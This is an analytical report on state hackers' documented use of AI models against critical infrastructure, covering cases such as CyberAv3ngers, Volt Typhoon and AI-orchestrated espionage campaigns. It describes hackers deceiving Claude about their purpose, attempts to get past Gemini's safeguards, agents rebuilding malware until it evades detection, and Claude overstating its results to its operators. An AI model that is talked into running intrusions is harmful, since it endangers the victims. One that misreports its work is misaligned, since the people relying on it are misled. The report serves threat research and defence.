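# State hackers' documented use of AI models against critical infrastructure

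## How do states attack critical infrastructure, and how is their use of AI seen?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger a society, above all water, energy, transport and communications. The official US list also includes chemicals, finance and government. State hackers have broken into such services for years to spy, to cause damage, or to prepare to cause it later. Since February 2024, AI companies and governments have published threat reports (accounts of hostile activity they have observed) that describe some of these hackers using large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that read and write text and code. The hackers mostly ask a chatbot questions in the early reports, but in later ones they run AI agents, which are models connected to software tools so they can carry out a series of steps themselves.

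How much this matters to a waterworks depends on what it takes to attack a waterworks, and hackers had managed that without any LLM.

### From the office to the pump

A utility's information technology (IT) handles office functions such as email, billing and staff accounts, while its operational technology (OT) runs the physical equipment. An intruder in the IT network can steal data and delay administrative work, but an intruder in the OT network may be able to cut off the water supply. The two networks are often connected so that managers can get readings from the plant and engineers can log in from their desks.

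Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that do much of the switching in an OT network, operating pumps, valves and motors. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short stored program and sets its outputs. In a waterworks, the program may do little more than start a pump when the water in a tank falls below one level and stop it when the water reaches another. Anyone who can change the program or those levels can control the pump.

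Security teams divide an intrusion into stages, usually using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Attackers start with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target. They also rent servers or hijack other people's routers to hide their location. They then get in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Once inside, they look for more passwords, preferably an administrator's, map the network and move from machine to machine. They also set up a way to return and cover their tracks. The final stage is the effect, which may be data theft or, in an OT network, interference with the equipment. Attackers who stop before this stage and keep their access for later use are pre-positioning.

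The early stages consist largely of reading and searching, the middle ones mostly take scripting and patience, and the last may require knowledge of the specific plant.

### Two cases without AI

Some attackers can skip most of the stages. If a utility connects a PLC directly to the internet, perhaps so that a technician can reach it from home, and keeps the manufacturer's default password, an attacker only has to find the device and log in. CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, has exploited this kind of carelessness. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), a report on the group's use of ChatGPT, describes two of its attacks. In November 2023 the group compromised PLCs at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. The following month, an attack in County Mayo, Ireland, disrupted the water supply for two days.

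According to OpenAI, the group's campaigns often rely on default or weak passwords, or on well-documented flaws in PLCs, together with open-source tools that scan for exposed equipment. OpenAI drew this history from open sources and describes the group's link to the Revolutionary Guard as publicly reported, without confirming it. It mentions no loss of supply at Aliquippa and no use of AI in either attack. The baseline therefore includes a group with a probable state link causing real but local harm to a water service with very little skill.

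Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, works in almost the opposite way. The fullest official account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in four other countries. It draws on the US agencies' work at organisations that the group had broken into. Volt Typhoon studies a target's network, security measures and key staff before breaking in. It usually enters through a router, firewall or remote-access device, obtains administrators' passwords, and then logs in much as an employee would. Once inside, it rarely uses malware and relies instead on the administrative tools already on the machines, a practice defenders call living off the land. In some cases the hackers may have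 avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a login might raise an alarm.

After that they do little except come back, sometimes over several years, to take a fresh copy of the password database and check that their access still works.

The US agencies confirmed compromises of IT networks, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the mainland and in territories including Guam. In some of these networks they saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years. The group's targets and behaviour do not fit ordinary espionage, and CISA and its US partners assess "with high confidence" that it is pre-positioning itself to reach and disrupt OT in a crisis or war with the United States. In one confirmed case the hackers had moved to a control system and were in position to move to a second. In others they tried equipment vendors' default passwords on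 OT devices, a weakness that CyberAv3ngers also exploits.

Hackers who get into an office network do not always reach the operational systems. *Chinese hackers are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the industrial security firm Dragos found a group overlapping with Volt Typhoon inside the emergency services network of a large US city, where it had failed to reach the operational side. Volt Typhoon had caused no known disruption at that time, but it remains active. *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers an April 2026 advisory that names it among the groups that hide behind hijacked home and office devices. Six months later, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen, described how the group builds and dismantles such chains of devices every day. *Researchers uncover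 Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they had notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail and aviation.

### Has Volt Typhoon used an LLM?

People often mention Volt Typhoon and AI-assisted hacking together, partly because of timing. In the same month as the advisory, Microsoft and OpenAI published joint research on state hackers who used LLMs. Volt Typhoon is not among the five groups that Microsoft profiles in that research. Two of the five, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, have similar names because Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Typhoon" for China. The other three are Russian, North Korean and Iranian.

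Searches in early December 2026, under Volt Typhoon's several names, found no later public report that documents its use of an LLM either. Kapko's article on the hijacked devices does not mention AI. The researchers saw the group rebuild a chain in under two minutes, which points to automation, but ordinary scripts can do that. Lumen writes that attackers use generative AI to look for exposed devices and set up proxy networks, which is the sort of work Volt Typhoon does, but it is describing attackers in general. The nearest thing to a link is probably Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), on an AI hacking tool that several state groups have adopted. It lists six groups, including Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, but not Volt Typhoon.

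Finding no cases does not show that none exist. A group this careful might well avoid a tool like ARTEX. Joe Lin, who heads the offensive cyber firm Twenty, says its speed comes at the expense of stealth and depth (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). But a group this careful would also try to hide its use of a chatbot. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two explains the lack of known cases, because of how such use comes to light.

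### How investigators find out

In the 2024 research the trail began with the hackers and led to the chatbot. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, 160 of them state groups, through the digital identities they use and the infrastructure they attack from. The process went roughly like this:

1. Microsoft's analysts observed activity from infrastructure that they already associated with a known group.
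2. They shared it with OpenAI, which looked for matching use of its own services.
3. The companies examined what the hackers had asked for and sorted it by purpose, such as reconnaissance, scripting or the drafting of deceptive emails.
4. They disabled the accounts.
5. They published a summary.

This route has the advantage of basing attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, on evidence from outside the chatbot. Readers still have to take much of that evidence on trust. For example, OpenAI writes only that the CyberAv3ngers accounts appear to belong to the group, and cites an assessment from "a credible source" that it does not name.

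An AI company can also start from its own logs, where it sees the behaviour first and then has to work out who is responsible, with varying success. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one set of hackers has targets and methods "consistent with" Russian state espionage, and the company's attribution agrees with public reports that tie them to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Another set consists of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Anthropic calls their work espionage and finds that some of their collection matched state intelligence priorities, but this does not show that a state gave the orders. Investigators used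 to treat skill as a clue to state involvement, since only states had the resources for certain operations. Anthropic no longer considers it a reliable clue, because AI gives lone operators abilities that once required a team.

When investigators have no account records, they must infer AI use from the traces it leaves. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) includes such evidence. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 bait documents from one group, each with details specific to its target. File data showed that the hackers had produced dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft thinks an AI platform very likely made the documents. That is reasonable, though a template and a good list of names could explain some of the speed.

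### What the reports miss

An AI company can see only the activity on its own service, and hackers often use more than one. "Threat activity is seldom limited to one platform," OpenAI wrote in a report that CyberScoop covered. In one case, which concerned a Chinese law-enforcement agency's influence operations, the user uploaded status reports to ChatGPT that referred to models the agency ran locally, such as DeepSeek. OpenAI learned of that use only from the uploaded reports, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on private machines, where no company keeps a log. Tools such as ARTEX, which has no model of its own and draws on outside ones, make AI use still harder to trace. ARTEX's developer withdrew the public code in October 2026, but the FBI has warned that copies and modified versions still circulate, according to Constantin.

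Stolen access also makes hackers' use of AI harder to see. Software connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code the AI company uses to identify which customer to bill. A hacker with someone else's key gets free computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic caught him, but there is no way to know how many other hackers have undetected accounts, whether stolen or their own.

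The companies then choose what to publish from the cases they do catch. Microsoft called its five groups of 2024 a sample. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of a separate Anthropic analysis, reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Most of those accounts never became a published story. Companies also have an interest in publicizing disrupted plots, which show their safeguards at work. The published record can therefore establish that a type of misuse has happened, but it is a poor guide to how often, and it probably shows too little quiet, routine use and too much of the spectacular kind.

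### Two yardsticks for uplift

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so the companies estimate it, but they do not estimate the same thing.

In its CyberAv3ngers report, OpenAI asked whether ChatGPT gave the hackers anything they could not have got otherwise. It concluded that the model had given them no "novel capability, resource, or information", only limited help that publicly available non-AI tools could also provide. Anthropic asks how much more harm the attacker did with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth.

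The same case can show no uplift by the first measure and a large uplift by the second. In Anthropic's 2026 report, a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, belonging to over 40 corporate customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, which took about 34 hours. Thieves have stolen login tokens with ordinary tools for years, and Anthropic notes that none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique, so the uplift is nil by OpenAI's measure. It is large by Anthropic's because so few people attacked so many victims so quickly.

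MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack methods, has the same limitation. In its analysis of the banned accounts, Anthropic logged 13,873 observations of malicious activity, and every one fitted an existing ATT&CK category. The catalogue had no entry for an AI agent directing the whole sequence, so a count of techniques would have shown nothing new in these operations.

Both measures can be misleading when applied to infrastructure. The attack in County Mayo required no novel capability, so a finding that AI provides none is little reassurance. Speed and scale matter most to attackers limited by labour. That may well describe a small group hunting for exposed PLCs, but it much less obviously describes Volt Typhoon, which has been willing to stay in a network for five years.

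## What did state hackers ask chatbots to do in 2023 and 2024?

By early 2024, hackers from at least four states had used OpenAI's models, mostly for work that an office worker or junior programmer might give a chatbot. In 2020, professional threat analysts consulted by OpenAI had doubted that language models were worth significant investment for state hackers, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They had doubts because nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced much better text than existing methods, and because ways of steering their output were still crude.

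### Five groups, February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each published an account of their joint research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gives one sentence to each of five groups whose accounts the company had closed. Microsoft's account is more detailed and also describes whom each group was known to target. The table lists these known targets separately from the groups' requests to LLMs. Phishing means sending deceptive emails to get someone to reveal a password or open a harmful file.

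| Group | State link | Known targets | Requests to LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (also Fancy Bear) | Russian military intelligence | Defence, government, energy, transport, IT, NGOs | Satellite communication and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet (also Kimsuky) | North Korea | Experts on North Korea | Think tanks and experts; published software flaws; phishing text; basic scripts |
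| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Defence, shipping, transport, healthcare, technology | Phishing text; app and web code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Government, universities, communications, oil and gas | Companies and security tools; scripts; translation; phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | US defence contractors, government agencies, cryptographic technology | Intelligence agencies, public figures, regional politics; translation of technical papers; coding errors |

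Microsoft's attribution is most specific for Forest Blizzard, which it links to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence. It assesses that Crimson Sandstorm is connected to the Revolutionary Guard, and it calls the two Chinese groups state-affiliated. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington objected to "groundless smears and accusations against China", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald.

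Forest Blizzard targets energy and transport, and Charcoal Typhoon targets communications and oil and gas, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports that these groups asked an LLM about a power grid, a pipeline or a telephone network. Forest Blizzard's interest in satellites and radar comes closest, but Microsoft thought it might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. OpenAI writes that Charcoal Typhoon researched "various companies" but doesn't name them, so they could include an oil company.

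Most of the requests matched what the groups already did. Emerald Sleet poses as universities and NGOs to get experts on North Korea to share their opinions, and it used the models to find such experts and draft text for emails. Crimson Sandstorm generated one email claiming to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused when asked for code that looked malicious. Charcoal Typhoon and Crimson Sandstorm also asked about the later stages of an intrusion, such as how to get deeper access to a system or avoid detection on it.

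Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the LLMs it monitors closely, and neither company had seen a particularly novel technique. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Reuters. But while the companies could see what hackers requested, such as a draft phishing email, it was much harder for them to see whether the results fooled anyone.

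OpenAI concluded that its models offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of publicly available non-AI tools. It said the hackers' activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4 by outside security experts. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), those experts found that the model could draft realistic phishing text if they supplied background on the target. The model was poor at building exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and OpenAI saw no improvement over existing tools for reconnaissance or for moving through a network.

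### CyberAv3ngers, October 2024

The clearest infrastructure case of the period involves CyberAv3ngers, the group that had broken into water-system PLCs at Aliquippa. The evidence of a state link is fairly strong. SecurityWeek reports that the US government has named several alleged members and offered up to $10 million for information on them, and that the group is believed to be a front for the Iranian government. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that the company banned the group's accounts after a tip-off, and lists 17 examples of what the hackers asked.

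Six of the 17 requests concern industrial equipment. The hackers asked which industrial routers are common in Jordan, and for lists of the country's electricity companies, contractors and common PLCs. They also asked which industrial protocols can connect to the internet, what the default passwords for industrial devices are, and for help writing a program that could communicate with such devices. Some requests suggested an interest in Central Europe. The group's known targets had typically had ties to Israel, the United States or Ireland, so the questions may have been an early sign of new targets. OpenAI does not report any attack that followed from these requests.

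A search engine would have met most of these requests, as OpenAI points out. Manufacturers print default passwords in their manuals, and public databases list known flaws. A chatbot may save some hours of reading by listing a foreign country's electricity companies and commonly used PLCs in one answer, and perhaps more for someone working in a second language. It may also get some of them wrong, since GPT-4 was known to make things up.

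The help with scripts probably mattered more. CyberAv3ngers asked ChatGPT to create and refine scripts, some of which used public security tools to find vulnerable infrastructure automatically. The group depended on devices left open to the internet, so it could find more victims by checking more devices. If ChatGPT fixed a broken script, it could have raised the number of attempts without teaching the hackers anything new. Experienced programmers would have gained little from this, but a group that had relied on default passwords may have had few of them. OpenAI does not report whether the scripts worked or how many devices they found.

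The remaining requests had little to do with PLCs. The hackers asked how to disguise malicious code and how to extract stored passwords from a computer they had already broken into. Intruders commonly use both techniques inside office networks, and OpenAI describes the questions as high-level. The requests could mean that the group wanted to go beyond hijacking exposed devices. The hackers also named software that nobody had publicly connected with the group, which gave defenders something to check.

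The published requests support OpenAI's conclusion that the group gained no novel capability, but they do not show how much faster the group worked. OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked how it had reached that conclusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI disrupts 20 campaigns to misuse its tech*.

OpenAI pointed to tests of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, as evidence about its models in general. The testers gave the model standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each of 172 tasks from hacking competitions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that it solved 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. These low scores cannot show that the model was of little use to CyberAv3ngers, because the competitions measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which a group that logs in with default passwords hardly needs.

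Other researchers had already got much more out of the older GPT-4 by turning it into an agent. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that this agent exploited 87% of 15 publicly known flaws in real software when given descriptions of them. Every other model tested failed on all 15, as did two standard security tools. How capable the same model looked could therefore depend on the software around it, and "limited" partly described how hackers were using it. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that CyberAv3ngers had built an agent.

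The October report also covers two hacking groups that did not target utilities. SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspects is based in China, sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff and asked ChatGPT for ways into the systems of a large car manufacturer. Storm-0817, an Iranian group, used the model to debug spyware for Android phones and a tool for collecting Instagram profiles, which it appears to have tested on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. OpenAI learned of all three groups from outside tips, so it probably missed others that nobody reported.

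### Gemini, January 2025

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covered a wider group of hackers. Google's analysts searched for known state groups among the users of Gemini, the company's chatbot, and found some from more than 20 countries. They counted over 20 China-backed groups, over ten Iran-backed groups, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. A Google spokesperson told the trade publication TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

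The Iranian groups used Gemini most. APT42 accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use, and used it to write phishing text, research defence experts and list published software flaws. Other Iranian groups researched drones, satellite jamming and Israel's missile defences. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator automating routine tasks, except that many of the tasks would help an intruder get deeper into a network. The Chinese groups also researched US government networks, and tried and failed to get help reverse-engineering a security product.

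North Korean hackers used Gemini to develop malware, support phishing, and draft cover letters. Google thinks the letters were for the North Korean government's scheme to place its IT workers in Western companies under false identities. The three Russian groups used Gemini very little, and most of that use looked harmless. One group had it rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language and add encryption to existing code. Google could not tell why the Russian groups used Gemini so little, but suggested that they might be avoiding a platform that an American company could monitor, or running their own models.

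North Korean hackers were also the only ones to show a clear interest in industrial systems. Google reports that they researched operational technology and industrial networks, along with nuclear power plants in South Korea. They asked about the plants' locations, recent news and security status, and Gemini returned facts that anyone could easily find online. Google treats this as research on a topic of strategic interest to the North Korean government and does not connect it to an intrusion. Asking about a plant's security is closer to target research than Forest Blizzard's questions about radar were, but it is still background reading.

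Google saw hackers make only a handful of attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards, all of them basic. The hackers mostly copied methods others had published or repeated a request in different words. Gemini refused, and in one case the user gave up. According to Google, the model produced nothing that could plausibly have been used in a successful malicious campaign.

In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, pointed out that hackers can get a lot of useful code without asking for anything openly malicious. Her example was a Chinese group that had Gemini write code for reading a Windows computer's event logs remotely, which administrators do every day. Safeguards that look for malicious requests would also fail to block most of the help CyberAv3ngers wanted.

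Google concluded that AI was useful to hackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It let them work faster and in greater volume, but Google had seen no sign of novel capabilities. For skilled hackers, the company compared it to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that security testers and criminals both use. That comparison is not reassuring, because such toolkits let anyone who can run them easily use other people's methods.

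Google's own researchers soon tested part of this verdict. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini model 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, only one of them in the hardest category. They too concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale, but they thought tests focused too much on exploiting flaws, when models showed significant potential in reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access. A patient group like Volt Typhoon spends most of its time on those stages.

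### Companies judging their own products

All of these verdicts came from companies with a commercial interest in defending their products. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and also sold security software. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create" (Associated Press, in Euronews' *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, China and Russia starting to use generative AI*, 2024).

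The timing also suited the companies. VentureBeat noted that Microsoft and OpenAI published two days before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, and made pledges about safe AI at the same time. Google released its report with advice for policymakers, collected under the title *AI and security* (2025). Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that "the defenders are still ahead — for now" and asked for trade and export policies that would help American companies outcompete Chinese ones. His argument works best if readers think the threat is serious enough to justify government support, but not so serious that they blame Gemini.

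To their credit, the companies disclosed cases that hardly anyone else could have seen. OpenAI found that hackers mostly used its models after setting up email and other accounts but before sending out finished malware, a stage between what email providers see and what victims see. Storm-0817's spyware, for example, was still in development when OpenAI came across it. The companies could have hidden the misuse by closing the accounts and saying nothing, and before February 2024 AI companies had published almost nothing of this kind.

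Outside researchers mostly agreed with Google's findings. Delamotte told TechTarget that they matched what she and others had observed. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, another security company, also told TechTarget that he agreed, and he had not seen AI produce sophisticated or previously unseen malware. Their agreement carries some weight because both work for companies that sell protection against hackers and have little commercial reason to understate the threat. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also finds that hackers used LLMs to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks, but it relies on the AI companies' own reports and so adds little independent support. Google's assessment is also more credible because the company changed it in November 2025, when it reported new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active use (Google, 2025).

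The lack of numbers is harder to excuse. Burt and his counterpart at OpenAI, Bob Rotsted, would not tell Reuters how much activity they had seen or how many accounts they had suspended. Google counted groups but did not publish how many requests they made. If AI's main benefit was speed and volume, as the companies concluded, outsiders would need these figures to estimate it. The nearest published figure comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks but do not report how many helped the attacker.

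## When did AI begin to carry out state intrusions itself?

In the first documented case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies. Over the following year, criminals, activists and a probable Russian espionage group built similar systems. Few of their known victims ran water, power or transport services. In the state-linked case that came closest to infrastructure, in Vietnam, people still carried out the intrusion and used AI as an assistant.

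### Nine months in Vietnam

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a Chinese actor, possibly a group, that had used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thinks the aim was probably to collect intelligence. It does not explain what the agricultural systems managed or mention operational technology or any disruption.

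The actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which correspond roughly to the stages of an intrusion. Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese networks, improved the actor's password cracking, helped with exploits that give an intruder administrator rights, and analysed results to plan the next move. A year earlier, CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT for a much narrower range of help. But Anthropic says Claude served as an adviser, programmer and analyst, so people were still running the tools and deciding what to attack.

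The attribution is fairly weak. Anthropic found the actor's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets "consistent with" Chinese state hacking, but it does not name a known group or claim that a state gave the orders. A contractor working without orders, in the hope of selling the results, would fit the same description.

### Malware that asks a model for instructions

In June 2025, Google found APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence, using malware that sends requests to an LLM. Microsoft calls the group Forest Blizzard, and the 2024 research found that it had asked chatbots about satellites and radar. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the malware, called PROMPTSTEAL, which the group used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim types in descriptions of pictures, the program sends its own requests to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese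 model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Qwen returns commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the hackers.

This was the first time Google had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The commands were routine, and a competent programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. Leaving them out gave antivirus software less to recognise, but it also made the malware dependent on an outside service and on access tokens that were probably stolen. Google names no infrastructure operator among the victims.

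Google also found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite its code. The program could not yet compromise a computer, and its file names suggested that it came from criminals seeking money rather than from a state.

Relying on a chatbot could also expose the hackers. MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, asked Gemini to help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

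### The campaign of September 2025

People still planned and ran the operations in the Vietnamese and APT28 cases. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a different kind of campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG-10002 in a later report). The company spent ten days determining the campaign's extent and closing accounts. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but Anthropic's full report does not set out the evidence for this.

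The hackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. Claude split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other copies of itself, which worked in parallel. The surrounding software tracked progress, so an operation could resume days later without anyone reconstructing it. The hackers deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. The table shows how they divided the work, as Anthropic describes it.

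| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Chose the organisations and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote, tested and used an exploit (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved their use and access to sensitive systems |
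| Taking data | Searched a database, copied it and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to keep (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote them throughout | None |

The times come from two examples and do not describe a whole campaign. Overall, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The initial targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Chemicals and finance are on the official US list of critical infrastructure, but Anthropic confirmed access only to "major technology corporations and government agencies".

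A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), goes further and says the group compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets" in several countries, but it does not name a sector. The researchers may have learned more about the victims since November, or they may be using "critical infrastructure" in its wide official sense, which could include a large technology company. Neither account mentions OT or any disruption, and the known harm is stolen data.

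Anthropic found evidence that, once the hackers had the intelligence they wanted, they handed their continuing access to other teams. This is more worrying for infrastructure than the list of targets, because pre-positioning begins in much the same way. If AI agents can open many networks with little effort, a patient group like Volt Typhoon could take over the few that interest it. Anthropic does not report that the hackers in this campaign planned to disrupt anything.

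### What the errors cost

Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Such checking can greatly reduce the gain from using AI. Suppose a campaign would take 100 hours of skilled labour without AI. If AI does 80–90% of the work, people spend 10–20 hours on the rest, and the same team can do five to ten times as much. If checking the AI's errors adds 10 hours, people spend 20–30 hours, and the team can do about three to five times as much. If checking adds 30 hours, the team can do only about two to two and a half times as much.

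All of these figures except the 80–90% are invented, and they assume that people would have needed the same time for the tasks the AI took over. They also leave out the success rate. If a team saves four-fifths of its labour but breaks into half as many of its targets, its gain is much smaller than its saving in hours. Anthropic reports a handful of successes among roughly 30 targets, but nobody knows how many the same hackers would have managed by hand.

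### How strong is the evidence?

In November 2025, outside security researchers reasonably objected that Anthropic's report gave them too little to check. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that others can use to look for the same hackers. It also did not explain how it had measured Claude's share of the work.

The pace of the operation, thousands of requests at several per second, shows that the work was automated, since no person could type that fast. Anthropic also treats it as proof that the AI was working autonomously, but an ordinary scanning script easily exceeds that pace. Claude's logs would show whether Claude or the hackers' own software was deciding what to do next, but only Anthropic has them.

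Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps. Guru and colleagues describe the hackers' setup in more detail and count 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques, but Guru and colleagues rate this group as the most dangerous they have observed because of how it chained them together. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators of compromise for several groups but not for this one, so the figure of 80–90% remains one company's estimate. The claim that an AI agent can carry out most of an intrusion is much easier to believe now, because other hackers have done it and Google has found some of them independently.

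### The method spreads in 2026

Google's threat reports show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, Google was describing the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The September edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers state groups at very different stages of adopting AI.

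One Chinese group was experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Another, APT24, used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to spreading propaganda. Iran's APT42 used AI to find email addresses, research its targets and translate bait messages, much as it had in 2024. A North Korean group used AI to support cryptocurrency theft. SecurityWeek mentions no water, energy or transport operator among the state groups' targets.

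The 2026 cases from Microsoft and OpenAI also include many older uses of AI. The North Korean group that Microsoft studied produced bait documents in bulk, and the Chinese law-enforcement agency in OpenAI's report ran influence operations. Neither case shows an AI agent carrying out an intrusion for a state.

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains a clearer example of AI carrying out intrusions itself. It describes hackers it calls GTG-20006, whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. Public reports link them to Midnight Blizzard. The group automated much of its work, though people still chose each target. AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. In some intrusions, Claude ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks.

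The agents also maintained the group's malware. They monitored whether security products detected it, and if one did, they modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on each detection forcing attackers to spend days or weeks on new development. Anthropic argues that hackers can now, at least in theory, rebuild their tools faster than defenders can update their products. That would help groups that depend on malware more than it would help Volt Typhoon, which rarely uses any.

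GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its closest target to transport was a Southeast Asian government body concerned with tracking ships, but Anthropic does not report a successful intrusion there. The group also compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach travelling officials. This was serious espionage, but none of it would have given the hackers control of physical infrastructure such as pumps or power lines.

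The Chinese speakers in Changsha, whom Anthropic calls GTG-10007, had energy companies among their roughly fifty targets, but Anthropic reports no breach of an energy company and has not shown that a state directed the work. The group's AI workflows scanned and probed organisations around the world, while its hands-on intrusions were all in China. The companies that Anthropic reports it breached were in education technology and retail. The group also obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

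The group's research may matter more than its intrusions. It set AI agents to look for unknown flaws in network appliances, including the kinds of firewalls and remote-access equipment through which Volt Typhoon usually enters. The agents examined the devices' software, proposed flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory, repeating the process until something worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Some may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings a year earlier, but the group did confirm several flaws in a major security product in its own lab.

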